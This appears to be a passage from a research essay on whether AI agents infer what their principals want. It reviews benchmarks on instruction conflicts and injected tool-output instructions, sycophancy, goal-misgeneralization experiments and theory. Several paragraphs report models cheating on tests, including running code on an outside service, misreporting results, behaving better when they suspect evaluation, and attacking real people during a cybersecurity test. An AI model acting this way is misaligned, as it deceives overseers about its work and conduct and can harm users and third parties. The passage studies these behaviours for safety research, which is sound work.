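An early example of the first substitute comes from 2022, when Shah and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3, asks for the values of any unknowns and gives the answer once it has them all. It then gave ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns.

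Gopher then handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, asking for each value before it answered. But it also asked questions when nothing was unknown. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied "6". Shah and colleagues describe its learned goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

Gopher's weights did not change during this test, so the ten dialogues served as its training data. The rules "ask for every unknown" and "ask at least one question" fit all ten equally well. The description mentioned expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", which should have shown that the first rule was intended, but the examples apparently influenced Gopher more.

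Gopher was trained to predict text rather than to help users. After ten dialogues in which the computer starts with a question, it is reasonable to predict that the next one will start the same way. Developers now train assistants to follow instructions, and a leading model of 2026 would be unlikely to ask for the value of 6. Less obvious versions of the error are easier to imagine. For example, if a user's first ten questions all needed short answers, a model might keep its eleventh answer short when the user needed a long one.

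### Obeying whoever is speaking

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when their instructions conflict. The benchmark has 3,538 examples across nine tasks and gives the highest priority to the system message, in which a developer sets the model's job. The user's current message comes next, then the earlier conversation, and finally tool outputs. In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from whatever the user sends, and the user sends a passage with a request to translate it into Spanish. The model should list the verbs in both the passage and the request.

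The researchers ran each task in three ways. They put all the instructions into a single message, then spread them over several sources that agreed, then made the sources conflict. These are the average scores, out of 100, for six of the 13 models:

| Model | Single message | Sources agree | Sources conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
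| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

All six models could do the tasks, so the low scores in the last column come mainly from following the wrong instruction. In 87% of the errors on tasks about formatting rules, the model followed only the lower-ranked instruction.

The most recent message mattered a great deal. In conversations with two user messages, the six models averaged 59.5 when only the first message contradicted the system message's formatting rules, and 17.7 when both did. This resembles the kitchen robot that follows the nearest person. Following the latest message usually works, because people change their minds in conversation and expect the model to keep up.

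Forceful wording mattered too. On text-generation tasks, the average score rose from 28.3 to 50.6 when the higher-ranked instruction was stricter, for example by forbidding any other output. It fell to 10.4 when only the lower-ranked one was stricter. Stating the order of priority in the system message barely helped. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 14.0 to 17.1, while GPT-4o got worse at several kinds of task.

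Some of this may not count as serving the wrong principal. Someone who asks for a translation presumably wants one, and the user and the developer are both principals. The scoring also penalizes a model for asking which instruction to follow, which a good human assistant might do. The tests in which an attacker plants an instruction in a tool's output are clearer, because the attacker is not a principal. In those tests, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.0 to 62.5, and GPT-4o mini scored zero.

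Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did best because OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions by source. If so, training on conflicting instructions can teach models to consider who is speaking. Models might still learn only that text in a certain position takes priority, which is another proxy, though a more useful one. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. But distinguishing between sources still matters for proposals to align models to follow instructions, because a model has to know whose instructions to follow.

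### Pleasing the user or the rater

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. One way to detect it is to keep the facts the same and change who is asking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presented moral conflicts to 11 language models, once from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. At least one of those answers must fail a user who wanted an honest opinion. Some users may have wanted comfort instead, but a model that sides with whoever is asking has not inferred which of the two the user wanted.

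Training can encourage this directly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the part of the reward that kept sycophancy in check.

Such cases may not be goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct reward. If raters prefer flattery, a model that flatters them has learned what training rewarded, and more varied users would not help unless they rated differently. Shah and colleagues had the same difficulty classifying a failure of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. It may have been trained mostly on innocent questions, for which informative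 answers are also harmless. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such questions. Shah and colleagues therefore leave open whether the model had learned a proxy or what its raters wanted.

When a program does the scoring, the corresponding substitute for inferring intent is passing the check without doing the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model being tested tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service.

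Better inference alone might not prevent cheating, since a model may already know that its principal would object. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The line did not change the task or explain what the principal wanted, so Fable 5.2 could probably already tell that the shortcut was unwelcome. In some other runs, it misreported the numbers in its own code, which made its solutions look more legitimate than they were. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

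### Stating the intention before acting

Some evidence suggests that language models can infer more than they normally use. In the HandMeThat benchmark, a model reads a text description of a simulated household. A simulated person might put several books into a box and then ask, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The earlier actions suggest that "that" is a book.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, compared models that went straight to an action with models that first worked out what the person wanted from them. They tested GPT-4 Turbo with prompts, and also trained small networks of about five million parameters from scratch. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

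| Request | People | GPT-4 Turbo, direct | GPT-4 Turbo, intention first | Small network, direct | Small network, intention first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 100 | 82 | 80 | 77.7 | 89.0 |
| Clear from past actions | 80 | 25 | 36 | 55.3 | 74.0 |
| Clear from actions and choice of words | 40 | 13 | 18 | 36.3 | 52.3 |
| Still ambiguous | 30 | 9 | 17 | 38.3 | 42.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo did not improve on unambiguous requests, where there was little to infer. On requests whose meaning was clear from past actions, it improved from 25% to 36% without any change to its weights, so part of the problem was that the model wasn't using an ability it already had. Wrong intentions made up 31% of its failures on these requests, and invalid or imaginary actions made up 36%.

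In the small networks, one part predicts the task the person has in mind, and a second part chooses the actions. The second part receives the predicted task instead of the person's words, so it has to rely on the inference. Training the two parts separately worked better than training them together. On unambiguous requests, for example, separately trained networks completed 89.0% of tasks, compared with 74.3% for jointly trained ones.

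The small networks' advantage over people on the two hardest kinds of request is a reason for caution. Wan and colleagues say the last kind can't be resolved from the available information without strong expectations about what the person is likely to do. The networks had seen many examples of this simulated person in training, and the human players presumably had not. The networks had probably learned this person's habits as well as how to infer intentions, much as the Minecraft assistants learned their training partners' habits. Testing the networks in a household with different habits would be a better test.

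### Combining a language model with explicit inference

Another approach is to let a language model handle the words and to write the inference by hand. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built such a system, called CLIPS. It starts with a list of possible goals. For each goal, a planner works out how the person and the assistant could reach it together. The system then compares these plans with what the person has done and said. Roughly, it calculates

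P(θ | actions, words) ∝ p(θ) · P(actions | θ) · P(words | θ).

The language model supplies only part of the last term. It estimates how likely someone is to phrase a given command in these words. The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible.

In one test, the person wants one of four gems behind locked doors and asks the assistant for help with keys or doors. If the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, CLIPS fetches both, while a system that takes the request literally may fetch one. Across 30 such problems, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the person's words and 0.31 when it used only their actions. Human participants averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, averaged 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing.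 But it was given only the last frame of each scene, and Tan and colleagues suspect that it struggled with the layout and the planning rather than with language alone.

Even an inference rule written by people can easily go wrong. CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan in which the assistant does its share. If the assistant has stood still, it might take its own inactivity as evidence that the person's goal needs no help. Tan and colleagues prevent this by having the assistant ignore its own actions when it updates its beliefs about the goal. A network trained only on rewards would have to learn to do this.

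CLIPS shows that a language model can be a useful part of a system that infers intent, but not that a language model can infer intent on its own. CLIPS needs someone to list the possible goals, which is feasible for four gems or a dozen household chores but hardly feasible for everything a chatbot's users might want. It also cannot ask a question when it is unsure.

### Models that recognise tests

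A model that can tell tests from ordinary use could serve its evaluators well and other people badly. When Anthropic audited its Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The figure therefore doesn't show that the model serves people worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Tests of OpenAI models, summarized in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, did measure a change in behaviour. Deleting thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning raised covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered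 it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It is therefore hard to dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought nobody real was involved. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is also only weak evidence that a model has learned to serve people in general.

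## In theory, would enough variety of principals force intent inference?

Many of the failures described so far came from agents trained with little variety. The sphere-visiting agent trained only with reliable experts, the agents in the SocialAI School practised with five kinds of object, and each Minecraft assistant trained with a single model of a human builder. Defenders of goal inference can reply that the training sets were at fault and that designers should vary the principals as widely as the goals.

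### The case for variety

Suppose the principals in training differ in their goals, skills and bodies, and in how honestly they show what they want. An agent that copies movements will fail with principals whose bodies are unlike its own. An agent that reproduces outcomes will fail with clumsy principals, who often produce the wrong one. An agent that trusts every demonstrator will fail with misleading ones, and an agent that memorizes one partner's habits will fail with almost everyone else. An agent could patch each shortcut with another, but it would need more patches as the principals became more varied. The strongest form of the reply is that every shortcut fails somewhere in training, and only intent inference scores well throughout.

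The theoretical basis for this is Ortega and colleagues' result that an ideal memory-based meta-learner acts on the probabilities P(θ|h). The result follows from how training samples episodes. Suppose that in a long training run the agent sees the same history h in a thousand episodes, and the principal wanted tea in 700 of them and coffee in 300. The agent can't tell these episodes apart, so it has to respond to all of them in the same way, and the response that gets the most reward on average is the best one for a 70% chance of tea. The episodes that share a history already occur in the proportions Bayes' rule gives, so nobody needs to program the rule into the network. The agent's prior, its set of probabilities before it sees any evidence, is how often each case occurs in training.

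The same reasoning applies to anything that varies between episodes, not just goals. Write k for the kind of principal, which covers skill, body and honesty. The ideal agent then acts on

P(θ, k|h) ∝ P(h|θ, k) · p(θ, k),

so it works out what sort of person it is dealing with and what that person wants at the same time. It would treat a wrong turn by a clumsy principal as a probable slip, and the same turn by a careful one as a clue.

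Real networks can come very close to this ideal on simple tasks. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks on each of 14 tasks for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour. Ten tasks involved predicting random sequences, such as flips of a biased coin, and four were choices between two slot machines. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agent. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but ended up behaving alike. The critics' argument leaves the choice between rules to the learner's biases and to chance, but chance hardly affected the final behaviour in these tasks.

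Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the networks stored in memory with the running totals that the ideal agent keeps. The two matched well, but not perfectly. The networks probably stored more than they needed, such as the order of heads and tails when only the totals mattered.

But these tasks were favourable to the theory. Any sequence of heads and tails can occur in training, so a network that predicts coin flips never meets a history that was impossible in training. The sphere-visiting agent did meet one when an expert repeatedly led it into a penalty. Mikulik and colleagues also warn that, in more complex cases, the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, or training may not reach it.

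### How rare can misleading demonstrators be?

For an ideal agent, they can be very rare. Suppose that following a reliable demonstrator leads to a penalty 1% of the time, through the agent's own mistakes, and following a misleading one leads to a penalty 90% of the time. If penalties are otherwise independent, each one multiplies the odds that the demonstrator is misleading by 0.90/0.01 = 90. If 1 in 1,000 training demonstrators is misleading, the odds after two penalties are

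(1/999) × 90 × 90 ≈ 8.1,

or about 8 to 1 that the agent is following a misleading demonstrator. The table gives the same calculation as probabilities, for different training sets.

| Misleading demonstrators in training | After 1 penalty | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 42% | 98.5% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

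The agent needs only one or two more penalties to recognize misleading demonstrators when they are a thousand times rarer, but it never recognizes them if they are left out altogether.

Ortega and colleagues give a general version of this for prediction. An ideal predictor's total loss is at most the logarithm of 1/p greater than that of a predictor that knew the true hypothesis from the start, where p is the prior probability of that hypothesis. The limit is about 10 bits for a prior of 1 in 1,000 and about 20 bits for 1 in 1,000,000, however long the sequence is. So if networks were ideal learners, designers would need to include every kind of principal, but not many of each.

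### Why a nearly ideal agent may not learn this

In practice, training only gets close to the optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem on rare distinguishing situations applies to principals too. Let α now be the share of training episodes in which trusting the demonstrator is a mistake. If α is no larger than the training tolerance ε, an agent that trusts every demonstrator can count as trained.

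The theorem also gives a lower bound on the loss after training. If a share β of the demonstrators are then misleading, and trusting one reduces the agent's return by more than C, the agent falls short of the best achievable return by more than β × C. Suppose α is 0.001 and ε is 0.005, so the trusting agent passes. If half the demonstrators it later meets are misleading and trusting one reduces its return by more than 0.8, it loses more than 0.4 on average.

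Rare cases are enough for the ideal agent but may not be enough for an approximate one, and the demonstrator example shows why. The first two times the agent follows its demonstrator, it gets two penalties in a share of episodes equal to

0.001 × 0.9² + 0.999 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0009,

or 9 episodes in 10,000. In 89% of those episodes the demonstrator is misleading. Bayes' rule compares only the episodes that contain this history, so it makes no difference that there are so few. But the training score is an average over all episodes. A network that responds to two penalties in the worst possible way loses at most 0.0009 for it, which training may never correct.

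Designers could make misleading demonstrators more common in training than they are in life. If they appear in 20% of episodes, an agent that trusts everyone loses a lot of reward. This works for a shortcut the designers anticipated, but general variety spreads training more thinly, so it puts strong pressure on broad shortcuts and very little on narrow ones. Suppose principals vary in four traits, each with ten equally common values, giving 10,000 combinations. A shortcut that fails for one value of one trait can lose up to 0.1 on average. A shortcut that fails only for one particular combination, such as clumsy left-handed children who are joking, can lose at most 0.0001.

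Variety can also make the training task harder. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the best solution. They point out that, in the worst case, the number of histories that need their own response grows exponentially with episode length. More variety might then leave training further from the optimum, which raises ε, and make each kind of principal rarer, which lowers α.

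A network might still learn a general rule instead of the narrow shortcuts, if its inductive biases favour one. A shortcut that fails for one person in 10,000 is also a much smaller problem than one that fails for everyone, unless the agent ends up working mainly for that person.

### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the objective so that rarity no longer protects a proxy. Let z stand for everything about a training situation, including the principal's goal, skill, body and honesty. The agent's regret in that situation is the gap between the best return any policy could get there and the return its own policy gets:

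G(π; z) = max_π′ V(π′; z) − V(π; z).

Ordinary training minimizes average regret over a fixed distribution. Minimax expected regret instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is as small as possible:

min_π max_z G(π; z).

We can think of this as a game against an adversary that chooses the training situations. As long as the agent trusts everyone, misleading demonstrators produce the most regret, so the adversary keeps choosing them. This holds whether they made up 20% of the original distribution or one in a million.

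Their second theorem states that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best achievable return after training, for any mixture of situations the adversary could have chosen. This follows because, if the agent can see which situation it is in, one policy can do the best thing in every situation, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every situation, and so at most ε on average over any mixture. If the adversary only gets within η of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

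Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mixture must be within ε of the minimax optimum. Designers might find such a policy by some other method, but a guarantee against every mixture requires this property.

An adversary that looked for low returns instead of high regret could choose principals whose wishes are impossible to fulfil. The agent would score zero with them whatever it did, and would learn nothing. An adversary looking for high regret has no reason to choose them, because regret is zero when no policy could have done better.

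The guarantee applies to an ideal version of the training, and it assumes that the adversary can produce the relevant situations and that the reward is correct in them. In maze experiments from the same work, practical approximations usually resisted proxies better than random sampling did.

### When the agent cannot see whom it is serving

This theorem is difficult to apply to goal inference for a more basic reason. The zero in the proof depends on the agent seeing which situation it is in, but here the agent can't see the principal's goal or honesty. If an honest demonstrator and a misleading one look the same, no policy can be best with both.

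Abdel Sadek and colleagues cover this case in an appendix. Some regret is now irreducible, meaning that no available policy can avoid it. They guarantee instead that the policy comes within ε + g of the best achievable return, where g is the irreducible regret of the worst mixture of situations minus that of the mixture the agent actually meets.

An example shows how large g can be. A demonstrator points at one of two doors, and the agent earns 1 if it opens the right one. Honest demonstrators point at the right door and misleading ones at the wrong door. If the agent opens the door pointed at with probability q, its regret is 1 − q with an honest demonstrator and q with a misleading one. Its worst-case regret is smallest when q is ½, so the minimax agent avoids the proxy "trust everyone" by ignoring the demonstrator and choosing a door at random, which earns 0.5 on average. If 99.9% of demonstrators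 are honest, always trusting them would earn 0.999 on average, so g is 0.499.

The gap shrinks if the agent gets evidence. Suppose the same demonstrator points ten times, each round is worth 0.1, and the agent sees after each round whether it was right. It tosses a coin in the first round, learns which kind of demonstrator it has, and makes no more mistakes. Its worst-case regret falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and g is just under 0.05. So the guarantee is useful when the agent can learn what its principals are like early and at little loss, and weak otherwise.

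Once the worst regret is as low as it can go, plain minimax training gives the agent no incentive to do better in other situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that then reduces regret in those situations too. This helps if the agent can tell the hard cases from the others and so treat them differently. It would not help with a single round of doors, because the same choice determines the regret with both kinds of demonstrator.

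An agent trained on realistic frequencies would trust the demonstrator at the doors, which is sensible if most people are honest. So designers who want variety to force intent inference must choose between training on averages and training against the worst case. Training on averages uses what is known about how common each kind of person is, but can neglect the rare kinds. Training against the worst case protects the rare kinds, but can make the agent too suspicious of everyone else.

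### Principals outside the training range

Both theoretical results apply to principals that training can produce. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true case is among the hypotheses in the training distribution. The minimax guarantee covers new mixtures of the available situations, but not situations the adversary could never have chosen. A real person may fall outside both the training distribution and the set of situations available to the adversary.

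*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), a paper on meta-learning and uncertainty, identifies a related weakness. An ideal Bayesian agent is neutral about ambiguity, meaning that it acts in a new situation as if it knew the probabilities. An agent trained only with honest and misleading demonstrators would decide which type a confused one most resembled and act on that judgment with full confidence.

One response is to include some principals in training who act at random. Random behaviour gives every sequence of actions some probability, so the ideal agent can conclude that none of the familiar kinds of principal fits. However, it would then treat a person with unfamiliar but consistent habits as random and ignore them. This is safer than confidently serving the wrong goal, but the agent still hasn't inferred what the person wants.

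Another response is to change the training so that the agent recognizes when it lacks knowledge. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* proposes modified forms of meta-training for this and reports that they made agents sensitive to ambiguity in basic decision-making experiments. An assistant with this sensitivity might ask a question or wait when it meets an unfamiliar kind of person. Ortega and colleagues suggest adjusting how often each training case appears according to how well the agent does on it, so that an agent trained in an imperfect simulator explores the real world cautiously.

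New people also share many traits with the people in training. An agent that has learned these traits separately can handle someone who combines them in an unfamiliar way, but the Bayesian result doesn't guarantee that a network will learn them separately.

### Goals and biases that behaviour cannot separate

Training needs a known goal to score the agent against, and simulated principals provide one. With real people, designers might try to infer the goal from behaviour, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that behaviour alone can't determine it.

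They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p, which includes all the person's skills and biases, turns wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A person who walks to the mug may want the mug and be good at getting what they want. Or they may want to avoid the mug and be perfectly bad at it. In symbols, if −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

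(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so the two people behave identically in every situation. This is worse than the usual difficulty of reading people. If we can't tell whether Alice likes vegetables or eats them for her health, a healthy ice cream would help to settle it. No new situation separates a person from their exact opposite.

Simplicity does not decide between these explanations. A perfectly self-defeating person seems contrived, but a program that describes the opposite pair needs only two extra minus signs. Other absurd explanations are also very short, such as that a person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or wants only to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in any reasonable programming language, such explanations are about as short as any that fit the behaviour.

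They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer, because it has to specify many biases. For example, seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, since a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour. If so, simplicity would favour the sensible explanation over the absurd ones built from the behaviour itself, but the opposite pair would still be almost exactly as simple as the sensible one.

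Training with every kind of principal could therefore teach the agent to ignore what people do. Suppose the designers include as many perfectly self-defeating principals as sensible ones, and each self-defeating principal behaves just like a sensible one with the opposite goal. Behaviour then gives the agent no evidence about which of the two goals to serve, so an ideal Bayesian agent correctly learns to disregard it. In the earlier example, the agent could detect misleading demonstrators because penalties gave it evidence besides their behaviour, but real people don't come with a trustworthy penalty signal. The principals in training must therefore be varied enough to prevent shortcuts, but not so varied that behaviour stops being evidence about goals. The designers have to decide where that limit is, and they can't learn it from the principals themselves.

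Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that fill this gap normative assumptions, and they see "no reason for despair". A few of them might be enough, with data supplying the rest. For example, the assumption that people get what they want more often than chance rules out the explanation that a person is perfectly self-defeating, but it doesn't rule out every other absurd explanation. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. In goal-inference training, the designers build such assumptions into the simulated principals.

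An observer might also be able to infer a person's goal from the reasoning inside their head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, and she calls even though Bob is betting confidently. She may want to win the money and think her cards are strong enough, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. Even with access to that reasoning, the observer would need to know what the symbols in Alice's head refer to.

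For some purposes, designers can avoid the problem by assigning the goal. Participants in the Minecraft study worked from a blueprint, so the researchers knew what house each person was trying to build. Researchers could collect behaviour from thousands of very different people this way and score an assistant correctly on all of it. The data would include real variety in skills and habits, but it couldn't cover what people want when nobody has given them a task, which is much of what a general assistant would need to know.

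### Rules that no training case separates

Two rules can also agree on every case that designers can score. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

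The designers want a direct translator, which reports what the predicting part has worked out about the diamond. They may instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Whenever the labelers are right, the two reporters give the same answers and score the same. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

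An assistant that people score can likewise follow either of two rules: do what the principal wants, or do what the scorer will think the principal wanted. Adding more kinds of principal does not separate the two rules, because the score always reflects what the scorer thinks. If scorers sometimes make mistakes, the second rule scores higher. A minimax adversary wouldn't help either, because it measures regret with the same scores.

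Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to collect better data, and describe how each could fail:

- A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the case truthfully. This defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that simulates the best conclusion anyone could reach with human concepts.
- AI assistants could help people learn more about the world, so that they can label harder cases. But training may give the predicting part knowledge more cheaply than people can acquire it, even with help, so some cases would stay beyond them.
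- People could adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. But that model might have no place for familiar things such as diamonds, and people would then be unable to use it to answer the question.

They conclude that better data won't be enough in the worst case, and turn to regularization, which adds a preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well. This is also hard. One proposal was to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the predicting part, since a human simulator ignores much of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a reporter could get around this by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a human would find believable. Its answers would then vary with the state without being any more honest.

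However, Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their examples don't show that networks usually become human simulators. They find it plausible at first sight that a network would learn direct translation, because the part of the network that makes predictions already has to understand the situation, and reporting that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

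Another reply is to train the agent with simulated principals, whose goals the training program knows. Designers can then include episodes in which an onlooker would be fooled and reward the agent for serving the real goal anyway, so a rule of pleasing the onlooker loses reward. But designers can only include deceptions they know how to simulate, so a rule that matches their own best understanding would still pass every test. This hardly matters for an assistant that fetches mugs, because people can easily check whether it brought the right one, but it matters much more when an assistant's plans are too complicated for its designers to follow.

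## In experiments, how much variety has been enough?

We can work out from theory which kinds of variety would work in ideal conditions, but not how much a real network needs. Experiments have produced some figures, mostly from studies that varied either the world an agent acted in or the task it had to infer. Very few studies varied the demonstrators, which is the kind of variety that defenders of goal inference rely on.

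### Varying the world

In the game with apples and shields, Shah and colleagues stopped their agents from collecting useless shields by lengthening the training episodes from 25 steps to 100. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained this way picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. The longer episodes contained no new objects or rules, but they gave the agent time to experience a world without monsters, where collecting shields wastes time. This added a lot of variety, because trained agents often destroyed all the monsters soon after step 25, which could leave much of a 100-step episode without them.

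In CoinRun, a much smaller amount of variety made a large difference. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, though it didn't eliminate it. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even agents trained without any moved coins missed it less often than that. They were already slightly drawn to the coin, which may be one reason so few examples helped so much.

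Langosco and colleagues tested no share of distinguishing levels between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares from 1 level in 100,000 to 1 in 10, in three games in which a mouse explores a maze. The last column of the table shows roughly what share of levels had to be distinguishing before agents trained with domain randomization reliably pursued the intended goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
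|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the third game, an ordinary level has 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth having. A distinguishing level has 10 keys and 3 chests, so most of the keys are useless. Agents trained on too few distinguishing levels did well in ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones.

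The first two games both have a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, yet the game with the corner needed ten times as many distinguishing levels as the game with the dish. This may be because the corner never moves, which makes it easier to learn than something the mouse has to look for. The dish moves from level to level, as the cheese does, so it has less of this advantage. Whatever the reason, a percentage that works in one game is a poor guide to what another game will need.

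An agent can also learn the intended goal in some places and not others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one layout of the corner game and put the cheese in 122 different positions. Agents trained with a larger share of distinguishing levels found the cheese in more of these positions. An assistant could likewise improve unevenly, serving some unusual people well while still misreading others.

### How an adversary finds the rare levels

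Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried regret-based training, which in theory protects against rare cases. Their simpler version, prioritized level replay, has no second player inventing levels. The adversary is a procedure for choosing what the agent practises:

1. The program draws new levels at random, lets the agent play them without learning, and estimates its regret in each.
2. It stores the levels with the highest regret, up to a fixed number.
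3. The agent trains on levels from this store, and the program updates their regret.
4. As the agent masters a level, its regret falls, and a harder one can take its place.

Suppose that 1 level in 10,000 is distinguishing and the program draws levels in batches of 100. Under domain randomization, the agent sees a distinguishing level about once in 100 batches, learns a little from it and probably never sees it again. The replay program finds such levels no more often, but it keeps the ones it finds. An agent that runs to the corner earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, so its regret on that level is high and the program replays the level repeatedly.

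A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret. One high-regret level can therefore lead to many similar ones.

In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization failed. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. At zero, there are no distinguishing levels to replay, and the edits in the main experiments couldn't turn an ordinary level into one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even though none of the original levels were distinguishing.

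To get exact regret, the researchers used a program that solves each maze. When no such program exists, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score, usually by taking the agent's highest score so far in that level. It then subtracts the agent's current average to estimate regret. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary domain randomization. Suppose the best possible score in a distinguishing level is 3, but the agent wastes its time on keys and scores 1 every time. Its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary discards the level that the agent most needs to practise.

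This difficulty would probably be greater with people. The shortest route through a maze is easy to calculate compared with how well anyone could have served a particular person, given what that person revealed. If an assistant had always served a certain kind of person badly, its best score with them would be low, so its estimated regret would be low too.

### What decides when training does not

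When too few situations distinguish one goal from another, something other than reward must determine which goal the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in which goals agents learn. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object. Each of the resulting 108 agents then chose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had met before.

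Nothing in training determined how the agents should make these choices, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score every object for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

One strong influence was how readily the network picked up a feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. But the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So networks don't consistently favour either shape or colour, and it is hard to tell in advance which feature a network will favour.

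The second influence was what the agent had learned earlier. Agents remained attracted to features of their first target after training on another. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent became more attracted to it and learned less about the second target's other features.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the features of the target until the target's value reaches a fixed level. Their full model allows some features to be learned faster than others, and allows the network to confuse one feature with another. If we leave out both complications and set the level at 4, the model gives these values:

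| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
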